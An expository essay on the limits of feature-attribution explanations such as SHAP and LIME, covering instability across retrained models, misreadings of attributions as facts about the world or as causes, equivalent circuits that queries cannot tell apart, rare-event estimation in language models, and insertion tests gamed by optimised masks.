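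"Informative" is a low standard, since ruling out a single pattern is enough. An explanation can meet it and still mislead anyone who reads it in the natural way. Take a model with two features, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independently of the other:

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

The model is a tree of depth two that outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). Changing $x_2$ alone makes no difference, while changing $x_1$ alone lowers the output to 0. Yet the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 and that of $x_2$ is −0.5. Revealing $x_1$ first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, while revealing it second raises it from 0.5 to 1, so its two contributions cancel. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs regression models with the same fault, in which the feature that determines the prediction gets a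 SHAP score of 0. One of its examples is a continuous function with limited steepness, so this kind of smoothness does not prevent the fault.

Analysts often plot many people's SHAP values for a feature, such as age, against the feature itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show that these plots can also mislead. They trained models to predict heart disease. Among the 50 patients most similar to one patient, the SHAP value for age rose with age, but when they raised that patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. The plot shows only the part of the prediction that SHAP assigns to age, and changing someone's age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

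The plot does match the model's behaviour if the model adds up separate functions of each feature. Each person's SHAP value for age is then a point on the model's curve for age, shifted by a constant, so plotting enough people traces the curve unless it fluctuates sharply between the plotted ages. Günther and colleagues also prove that if each feature's SHAP values hardly vary among similar people with the same value of that feature, an additive model approximates the original well for that group.

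### Querying the model on the question itself

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model's behavior directly. An analyst who wants to know how the score responds to income can query the model with different incomes while keeping the other features fixed.

Their guarantee requires a limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose a new scoring model never changes by more than 2 points per £1,000 of income, and the applicant on £45,000 wants to know whether any income within £10,000 of hers would change her score by at least 5 points. If there is one, the score must still differ from hers along a stretch of at least £2,500 next to it, which is an eighth of the £20,000 range. A query at a random income in the range therefore has at least a one in eight chance of revealing a difference. The chance of missing it after $n$ queries is at most

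$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^n,$$

which is below 5% for 23 queries and below 1% for 35. If the score is flat, no query will show a difference, so the test never raises a false alarm. Evenly spaced queries are more efficient still, and here eight of them, £2,500 apart, would be certain to find the change.

The original loan model has no such limit, because its score jumps at £30,000. A jump between two large regions is easy to find, but if a model could contain arbitrarily narrow spikes, no number of queries would rule them out. Direct querying therefore also needs an assumption about the model, although each query does show the model's output for that input.

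The number of queries rises quickly if several features may change together. Trying only three values for each of ten features takes $3^{10}$, or 59,049, queries, and each further feature triples that number. An exact SHAP calculation can take even more. For ten features it covers 1,024 subsets, and averaging each over 100 records from the data takes about 100,000 queries. But SHAP's approximations remain practical for hundreds of features, while an exhaustive search does not. An exhaustive search also requires the analyst to choose a question first, whereas attributions are popular partly because they seem to answer many questions at once.

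Günther and colleagues' explanation cards combine the two approaches. Alongside the SHAP plot for age, the card shows how the prediction changes when someone varies the age of each of the 50 similar patients. Two lines mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, a doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to the model's behaviour for such patients. If they are far apart, as they were for the patient whose risk fell with age, the doctor should not read it that way.

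They also used a decision tree trained on German credit records to make a card for a rejected loan applicant. The card advises her to save at least 100 Deutschmarks, and states that this will work only if she doesn't also open a checking account. The condition matters because a single successful query shows only that one exact combination of values would get the loan. By the time she has saved the money, she will be older and other details may have changed.

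### Rankings that change with retraining

Attributions might also fail to predict which features the next version of a model will rely on. If a bank retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed, the new model may be just as accurate but use different features.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this puts a limit on any ranking of features by importance. They consider collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated, and measure a feature's importance to a model by a number such as its average absolute SHAP value. They would like a ranking to have three properties:

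- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model. This is faithfulness to a summary of the model's input-output function, and doesn't concern its computation.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides which of any two features ranks higher, without ties.

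"Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness property, which concerns what attributions sum to. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what methods with both can't predict.

Suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

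The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it in the proof assistant Lean, but the result depends largely on the premise that, for any two collinear features, the training procedure can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. They call this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data equally well. The two models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ from Janzing's example are an extreme case because they agree on all real data but rely on different inputs.

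How much the models differ depends on how they learn. Lasso, as in the gene study, tends to keep only one of two correlated features. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain, so the first tree captures much of the information the two features share through whichever one it picks. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting imbalance, $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the trees will use the first feature about 5.3 times as often as the second. In their simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Random forests train their trees independently and use the two features almost equally.

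Caraker and colleagues describe the ranking of two collinear features as a coin flip. This is accurate if the features are interchangeable, with the same effect on the outcome and the same relation to everything else. Swapping their roles in any model then gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Income and the debt ratio aren't interchangeable, and small differences can settle the order. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, rankings stopped flipping once the two features' coefficients differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9 the evidence is unclear, because for that same difference the paper reports flips in 48% of cases in one table and none in another. In a simulation of the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit, 28% of the reasons changed between models at a correlation of 0.9, and none changed at correlations between 0.5 and 0.7.

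Instability is still common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found it in 68% of 77 public datasets. *Signal or noise?* reports a similar problem for neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained with different seeds were all accurate, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. Equally accurate networks can have different input-output functions, however, so some of this disagreement may correctly reflect differences between them.

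Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. In their method, DASH, an analyst trains about 25 models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over all of them, and reports a tie between features whose averages are too close to separate. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two correlated features flipped 3.7% of the time with DASH, down from 18.7%. Some pairs need more models. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50.

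The averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the one model that scored the loan applicant. It can help a scientist decide which features to measure. But if the model that scored her relied on her income, the first explanation isn't wrong even if another seed would have produced a model that relied on her debt ratio. The seed changes how much a model actually relies on a feature, so Caraker and colleagues go too far when they write that a single-model audit for discrimination depends on the seed and not on that reliance. For work on a particular deployed model, such as debugging, they suggest reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning that the values may be unstable.

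## Do the explanations describe the world that produced the data?

The loan model ignores years in the job, so marginal replacement gives that feature zero credit for every applicant. The zero is correct about the model, but the bank can't learn from it whether people who stay in their jobs are more likely to repay. An analyst can learn that from an attribution only if the model has captured how repayment depends on the features and the explanation describes the model correctly.

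Suppose that the true outcome is $3x_1+x_2$, and that the two features are so similar that a model could easily learn $x_1+3x_2$ instead. An explanation can then go wrong about the world in two ways, or be right about it by luck:

| Model learned | Explanation ranks first | Right about the model? | Right about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+3x_2$ | $x_2$ | Yes | No |
| $3x_1+x_2$ | $x_2$ | No | No |
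| $x_1+3x_2$ | $x_1$ | No | Yes |

The last row is not far-fetched. In the gene study, conditional replacement gave credit to genes that the model had wrongly dropped.

Freiesleben and colleagues define an error for each step. Model error is the difference between the explanation of the best possible model and that of the trained model. Estimation error is the difference between the exact explanation of the trained model and the approximation that an analyst computes from limited data. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) splits model error into variance, which makes explanations differ from one trained model to the next, and bias, which remains after averaging over all of them. Retraining can therefore reveal the variance but not the bias.

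### How often people draw conclusions about the data

Many people who use explanation methods want to learn about the data. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, allowing multiple answers. Of the respondents, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to enhance trust, and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of method, at 70.6%. But 44.1% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% either hadn't evaluated its faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

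The survey asked about goals, whereas *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) examines the conclusions researchers draw. It reviews 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, and classifies 42.5% as treating the explanations as evidence about the real outcome. Park and Kim (2024), for example, interpreted SHAP values as showing which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

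Wang and colleagues counted claims of association as well as claims about causes. Their figure may not hold for business research in general, because they stopped their main search after finding 150 suitable papers among more than a thousand results. Their description of the labelling also mistakenly requires a severity rating of 4 on a scale that ends at 3.

### A negative score for a feature that helps

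Some of these claims are based on a misreading of what a SHAP value measures, so they would be wrong even with a perfect model. One typical claim on Wang and colleagues' list is that features with positive SHAP values promote the outcome and features with negative values suppress it.

Take a linear model in which each unit of a feature adds 2 to the output. The feature's average is 5, and one person has a value of 3. Her attribution is

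$$2\times(3-5)=-4 .$$

More of the feature would raise her output, as it would anyone's. Her attribution is negative because she has less of it than average.

Another claim on the list is that features with a positive average SHAP value have positive effects and should therefore be chosen. In a linear model, averaging over the baseline data gives zero for every feature, because the deviations above and below the mean cancel out. To find the direction of an effect, the analyst has to compare people with different values of the feature. The first person, with a value of 3, has an attribution of −4, and someone with a value of 6 has an attribution of +2. The attribution rises by 6 over 3 units, or 2 per unit.

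### Simulations with a known answer

Wang and colleagues used this correct reading to test whether explanations recover the truth. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases, each case with a yes-or-no outcome. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features, up to ten squared terms and up to ten interactions between features. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of model, such as boosted trees and neural networks, and explained the one that performed best.

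They scored direction by changing one feature of a case and checking whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. For LIME, they used the sign of the coefficient. To score strength, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, once for the trained model and once for the formula that generated the data, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. They scored strength for LIME the same way. Because the same method explained both the model and the true formula, many of the method's peculiarities should cancel out, so a low strength score mainly shows that the model differed from the true formula.

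On average, both methods did well on both tests, but some datasets gave much worse results. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score both fell to about 0.5. For the direction score, 0.5 is no better than guessing. A researcher with one real dataset has no formula to check the explanation against, so they can't tell from the explanation alone whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

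More accurate models had better explanations. SHAP's direction score was about 0.10 higher for each additional five percentage points of accuracy. But high accuracy didn't guarantee a good explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and found that their explanations sometimes differed sharply. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another.

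Correlation between features reduced the explanations' accuracy more than any other property of the data. In a third of the datasets, the correlation was set to 1, so one feature was an exact copy of another. If the true formula gives one copy a coefficient of 0.9 and the other −0.3, the data determine only their sum, 0.6, so neither a better model nor a better explanation method could recover the original split. The simulations were easy in another respect, since each dataset had at most one correlated pair, and real data usually have many.

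Wang and colleagues also found that when equally accurate models ranked the features similarly, the rankings tended to be close to the truth, so disagreement between models is a useful warning sign. The correlation between this agreement and the strength score was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME, but for direction it was much weaker, at 0.33 and 0.22. Whether the models made the same predictions was almost unrelated to strength.

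It is less clear whether averaging the ten models' explanations helps. The main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction score, but the appendix reports that it made the score significantly worse.

### The Bank Underground experiment

Cickovic and Serafino reached a harsher verdict in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. They simulated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, and in both the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data.

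They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to every model. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true coefficients, and repeated the procedure 500 times. With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, some of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

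This is good evidence that a ranking from a single model can be a poor guide to what produced the data, even when the true relationship is a simple weighted sum. Cickovic and Serafino also conclude that the methods make it harder to identify what drives *a model's* behaviour. Their experiment doesn't support that, because they compared the explanations with the coefficients that generated the data, not with what each fitted model used. In terms of the earlier table, the experiment can't distinguish a model that learned $x_1+3x_2$ and was explained correctly from one that learned the true relationship and was explained incorrectly.

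The linear regression could have helped settle this. By Hooker and Mentch's theorem, a linear model's permutation importance depends only on each feature's fitted coefficient and how widely the feature varies, and the same is true of the average size of its marginal SHAP values. If either ranking differs from the true one, the fitted coefficients must differ from the true ones or the features must vary by different amounts, and in both cases the explanation describes the model correctly. With 50,000 rows, the fitted coefficients should be close to the true ones unless the noise is large or some features are nearly duplicates. Publishing the coefficients next to the rankings would have shown whether the regression caused the difference.

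If the model is wrong about the world, the bank needs better data or a different model, but if only the explanation is wrong about the model, the bank needs a different explanation. Cickovic and Serafino suggest varying the inputs in "what if" experiments to see how the outputs change. This is a sound way to learn about the model, but if the model has learned the wrong coefficients, the experiments will reproduce its mistake.

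A common check in practice is to compare explanations with expert knowledge, as 44.1% did in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey. This check has the same weakness, because a doctor who sees an implausible feature at the top of the list can't tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

### Misleading scores from a perfect model

The doctor might also be looking at a perfect model and a correct explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with an outcome $Y$ and an unrelated quantity $X_2$. The other available feature is a measurement that mixes the two:

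$$X_1=Y-X_2 .$$

A model that adds $X_1$ and $X_2$ recovers $Y$ exactly. $X_2$ alone gives no information about $Y$, but the model needs it to correct the measurement $X_1$. Marginal SHAP values therefore give $X_2$ credit, and shuffling it makes the predictions inaccurate.

Features like $X_2$ are called suppressor variables. Breakfast size is one in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example. Haufe and colleagues describe another example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. A good model may still use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure reading is unusual for that patient.

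Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP with either kind of replacement, permutation importance and partial dependence among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. They conclude that such methods can't reliably support scientific discovery, because they require a non-zero score to indicate an association between that feature and the outcome. This is reasonable if the researcher wants to know what can be learned about the disease from age alone. But $X_2$ does carry information about $Y$ for someone who already knows $X_1$. That is also a fact about the world, and a high permutation score for $X_2$ reflects it.

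Freiesleben and colleagues' solution is to choose the question first and then work out which description of the model would answer it. Their example uses school records from Portugal and asks what maths grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese. The best possible model $m$, if trained to minimise squared error, returns the average outcome for each combination of features. Averaging its predictions over students who really have the Portuguese grade $x_p$ gives the answer:

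$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[m(X)\mid X_p=x_p\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_p=x_p\bigr].$$

This is a partial dependence curve with conditional instead of marginal replacement. For the suppressor $X_2$, the ordinary partial dependence curve rises by 1 for every unit increase in $X_2$. The conditional curve is correctly flat, because $Y$ has the same average whatever the value of $X_2$.

A real model only approximates $m$, so Freiesleben and colleagues put confidence intervals around the curve. For their neural network, the intervals were narrow for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 out of 20 and wide elsewhere, and most of the uncertainty came from the model. The intervals assume that the training procedure is right on average, which nobody can test. A researcher could instead average the students' actual maths grades, without a model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a model is worth using if the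 features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, as loan repayment does.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that importance scores offer insight into the process that generated the data only under certain conditions, and that scores from different methods need different interpretations.

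### From association to cause

Even a correct answer to the question about grades is only an association. It doesn't show that tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths.

SHAP's documentation includes a warning against treating SHAP values as causal effects, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and two colleagues. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, and trained a gradient boosting model to predict their decisions. According to the SHAP values, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, customers with bigger discounts are less likely to, and spending more on advertising helps. In the simulation, discounts help slightly, and neither reporting bugs nor advertising has any effect on renewal.

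Advertising and bug reports mislead for different reasons. The company in the example spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or have recently upgraded, and these customers tend to renew anyway. The data include both usage and upgrades, so an ideal model would not use advertising. The trained model did, and so represented the world incorrectly, because boosting was set up to favour simple models and advertising summarises several other features.

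The model correctly predicted more renewals among customers who reported more bugs. Customers who need the product more report more bugs and are also more likely to renew, but the data don't include that need, so even an ideal model would use bug reports. Comparing equally accurate models, as Wang and colleagues suggest, would probably not expose the problem, since bug reports would help all of them predict renewals.

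Dillon and colleagues tested the effect of advertising with a method called double machine learning. They predicted advertising from the features that might influence it, predicted renewal from those same features, and tested whether the unexplained parts of the two were related. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The method works only if the data include the common causes of advertising and renewal, so it couldn't correct for the customers' unrecorded need for the product.

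SHAP did capture the effect of the regional economy, which was independent of the other recorded features and of the hidden ones. More generally, according to Freiesleben and colleagues, the ordinary partial dependence curve of an ideal model shows a feature's causal effect if the other features account for all the common causes of that feature and the outcome, and include nothing that the feature affects. So marginal replacement can be right for a causal question about the world, although conditional replacement was right for the question about grades.

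### Suggesting hypotheses

Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about the data and other methods to test them. If a large attribution turns out to come from a suppressor or a correlated feature, the researcher has only wasted a test. Small attributions need more care, because a model may have dropped a feature that matters, as in the gene study, and a researcher who tests only the features with the largest attributions would miss it.

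Some studies use SHAP to form hypotheses about causes, then test them by other means. Zhang and Luo (2023) used SHAP to identify features that might affect restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed to estimate causal effects. Senoner and colleagues (2022) used SHAP to identify production settings that might affect quality in semiconductor manufacturing, then tested their hypotheses in practice.

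## Can different computations produce the same explanation?

Suppose a bank asks applicants on two separate forms whether they have another loan, and flags an application if exactly one answer is yes. The two answers are $a$ and $b$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A program could compute the flag in different ways. A "subtraction circuit" computes "$a$ or $b$" and subtracts "$a$ and $b$". An "addition circuit" computes "$a$ and not $b$" and adds "$b$ and not $a$".

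| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and not $b$ | $b$ and not $a$ | Output of either circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two circuits give the same output for every input, but their intermediate values sometimes differ. When both answers are yes, the subtraction circuit computes 1 and 1, which cancel out, while the addition circuit computes 0 and 0.

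Now take an applicant who answered yes on the first form and no on the second, and assume that all four inputs are equally likely. With neither answer revealed, the average output is 1/2. Revealing $a=1$ alone leaves it at 1/2, because $b$ could still be 0 or 1, and so does revealing $b=0$ alone. Revealing both raises it to 1. Whichever answer comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1/2, so the Shapley values are

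$$\phi_a=\phi_b=\tfrac12\left(0+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac14 .$$

The calculation uses only outputs, so it gives 1/4 and 1/4 for both circuits.

Any other method that only queries the model also cannot distinguish the circuits. Both return the same output for each input, so the method has the same information when it chooses the next input and ends up with the same set of inputs and outputs. LIME draws its samples at random, so its coefficients may differ slightly between runs, but they would differ just as much between two runs on the same circuit. Response times might reveal something about the computation, but perturbation methods record only the outputs.

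There are more candidates than these two. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts 56 different formulas that compute the same function using only "and", "or" and "not", nested up to three levels deep.

### Should equivalent models get the same explanation?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They argued that a good method should always give identical attributions for two networks with the same input-output function, even if the networks compute it differently. They call this property implementation invariance and note that LIME has it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as another method that has it.

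DeepLIFT, which works backwards through a network's internal values, does not. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The networks subtract the 1 at different stages. This changes their internal values when $x_1$ is below 1, but both output 0 in that case, so their outputs always agree. For the input (3, 1) both output 1, and for the reference input (0, 0) both output 0. The Shapley values are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$ in both networks.

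DeepLIFT compares each unit's value on the input with its value on the reference. In $f$, the change in $x_1$ contributes 3 to the final unit and the change in $x_2$ contributes −1, so the sum entering that unit rises by 2, from −1 to 1. The unit's output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions, to 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the contributions are 2 and −1, and the sum rises from 0 to 1. The output also rises by 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions unchanged.

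Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fault because two training runs can produce different weights for the same function, and they don't think the explanation should depend on which weights a run produced. This is sensible if the explanation is meant to describe the function, which was their aim. They acknowledge that their work does not address the logic a network uses. An implementation-invariant method can't help someone distinguish the logic of $f$ from that of $g$. DeepLIFT doesn't help much either, since nobody could tell from the numbers 2 and −1 that $g$ subtracts 1 from $x_1$ first.

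Calling an explanation "faithful" obscures this difference. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They then identify assumptions that researchers rely on when testing for faithfulness, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions.

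The two circuits contradict this assumption. Correct wiring diagrams of the circuits would fail the test because they differ, while the Shapley values of 1/4 and 1/4 would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg were reporting the field's assumptions and left judging them to later work. The problem remains unsolved for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't observe a model's decision-making directly, and that the substitutes they measure rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

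### Two ways to add on a clock face

Trained networks can also solve the same task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Networks with similar structures learned different algorithms, and adjusting a network's width or how strongly it used attention could abruptly change which algorithm it learned.

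Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds their angles by multiplying their coordinates. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers and doubles its angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the score that the Pizza algorithm assigns to a possible answer $c$:

$$\bigl|\cos\bigl(k(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

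where $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The Clock algorithm's score doesn't depend on the factor with $a-b$.

So the two kinds of network have slightly different input-output functions. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 7 + 1 both make 8. The point halfway between 4 and 4 is on the rim, and the factor is 1. But 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre, which has no angle, and the factor is 0. Trained networks use several values of $k$, so the network can still get the answer from other circles. An analyst who already knows both algorithms could tell a Clock network from a Pizza network by queries alone if they record the scores, but they would see no difference if they record only the final answer.

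Whether two computations count as different also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the network combines the groups to find the one answer they all favour.

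### Rare behaviour that queries miss

If two models agree on every possible input, no user will see them behave differently. An auditor who wants to know whether changing an applicant's sex changes the score doesn't need to know which circuit computes that score. The choice of circuit matters more to an engineer who plans to edit the model or reuse part of it. The engineer could distinguish the circuits by copying internal values from one run to another.

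But an analyst can rarely check every possible input. Four queries cover the two-form example completely. A loan application has about a trillion possible combinations if it lists income up to £200,000 and debt up to £100,000, both in whole pounds, and up to 50 years in the job. Two models may agree on every query an analyst tries and still have different functions.

Suppose that a model misbehaves on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random queries find at least one such input is

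$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the analyst would need about three billion queries. If a million queries turn up nothing, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the behaviour affects fewer than about three inputs in a million. LIME's usual 5,000 samples are all made from a single input.

A rate of one in a billion isn't negligible for a popular system. If a billion inputs arrive at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which are used so heavily that improbable events can become certain to happen eventually.

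In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether other methods can do better than random queries. They studied output tokens (words or parts of words) that three small language models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input, then gave each method only 65,536 calls to the model. With that many random queries, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion output even once is about 1 in 15,000.

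Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the output, then gives them less weight to compensate. An input made a thousand times more common than normal counts as a thousandth of a case. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to decide which inputs to favour. Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the output. One version records the network's final internal values on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 records this makes about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the method counts how many would produce the output.

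Both approaches did better than random queries, and importance sampling usually did best. But importance sampling fails if the search can't find any input that produces the output. The recombination assumes that the two parts are independent, not just uncorrelated, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that this assumption mainly makes the estimates for rare events too high.

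Another approach is to break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one sample in ten passes each of nine successive levels, one in a billion passes all nine. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. As a language model writes, the method uses the model's internal values to estimate which unfinished texts are most likely to end in the rare failure, and repeatedly shifts sampling towards them. This was more efficient than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

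These methods all need some sign that an input is getting closer to the rare behaviour. A loan model that approves anyone with an income of exactly £31,417 might give no such sign in its scores, so an analyst who can only query it might have to find that number by luck.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Researchers often judge image attributions by how well they predict the effect of hiding or showing parts of the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two such tests along with a new explanation method. The method hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives each pixel the model's average score for the versions in which that pixel was visible.

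The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and records the probability that the network assigns to its original answer. If the explanation is good, the probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. The score for either test is the area under the probability curve, which is roughly the average probability during the test. For example, if the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image visible, the insertion score is 0.66. High insertion scores and low deletion scores are better.

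Petsiuk and colleagues call these "causal metrics" and prefer them to checking whether an explanation highlights what a person would. A network might recognise a car partly by the road, and an explanation that highlights the road would then be right about the network. They also warn that masking can distort the test results, since a network may classify an image as a balloon if the visible part happens to be oval.

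Both tests use only outputs, even when researchers apply them to a method that uses a network's internals, such as Grad-CAM. Either test would give an explanation the same score for the subtraction circuit as for the addition circuit, so a good score can't show that the explanation is faithful to the computation.

### Maps optimised for the insertion test

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in image explanations. An explanation has output faithfulness if showing or hiding the highlighted pixels changes the output as it should, which the insertion and deletion tests measure. It has internal faithfulness if the network also reaches its answer on the partly hidden images through the same internal computation it uses on the original image. Their concern is that a single network can reach the same answer through different computations.

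To see whether a map could score well without being faithful to the network's internals, they built maps directly for the insertion test. At each of five visibility levels, from 10% to 90% of the image, they used the network's gradients to adjust which pixels were visible, over 100 steps, to raise the score of the original answer as far as possible. Each level kept the pixels visible at the level below. They averaged the five masks to make the finished map.

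On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, these maps had by far the highest insertion scores but the worst deletion scores, even though they looked like scattered fragments. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the masked images produced very different internal values from the original image. This suggests that the network was computing its answer in a different way, but removing part of an image always changes some internal values.

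A 2026 revision tested the idea more directly by switching off channels, which are groups of units that each look for one pattern across the whole image. For each original photograph, Zhang and McMillan went to a late layer of the network and switched off the channel that most reduced the probability of the network's answer. They then switched off the next most damaging channel, and continued until the probability had fallen to half or less. With the same channels still off, they repeated the insertion test and calculated how much of the score was left:

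| Map | Insertion score, VGG16 | Insertion score, ResNet-50 | Share left, VGG16 | Share left, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 36% | 38% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 39% | 43% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.516 | 37% | 41% |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.849 | 79% | 82% |
| Optimised with strict limits | 0.512 | 0.590 | 36% | 42% |
| Optimised with looser limits | 0.566 | 0.626 | 42% | 46% |

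With the optimised maps, the masked images kept 79% of their score on VGG16, another image classifier, and 82% on ResNet-50. They were therefore getting most of their score through channels that the original prediction depended on much less. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 left the scores almost unchanged, so the number of channels switched off doesn't explain the drop for the other maps.

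Zhang and McMillan also tested optimised masks on a completely black image. They optimised a mask towards each of the 999 categories that the network had not already chosen. The mask could replace black with another plain colour, which was enough to paint patterns that the network responded to. VGG16 chose the target category in 94.7% of cases and ResNet-50 in 97.1%, although the image contained nothing to explain.

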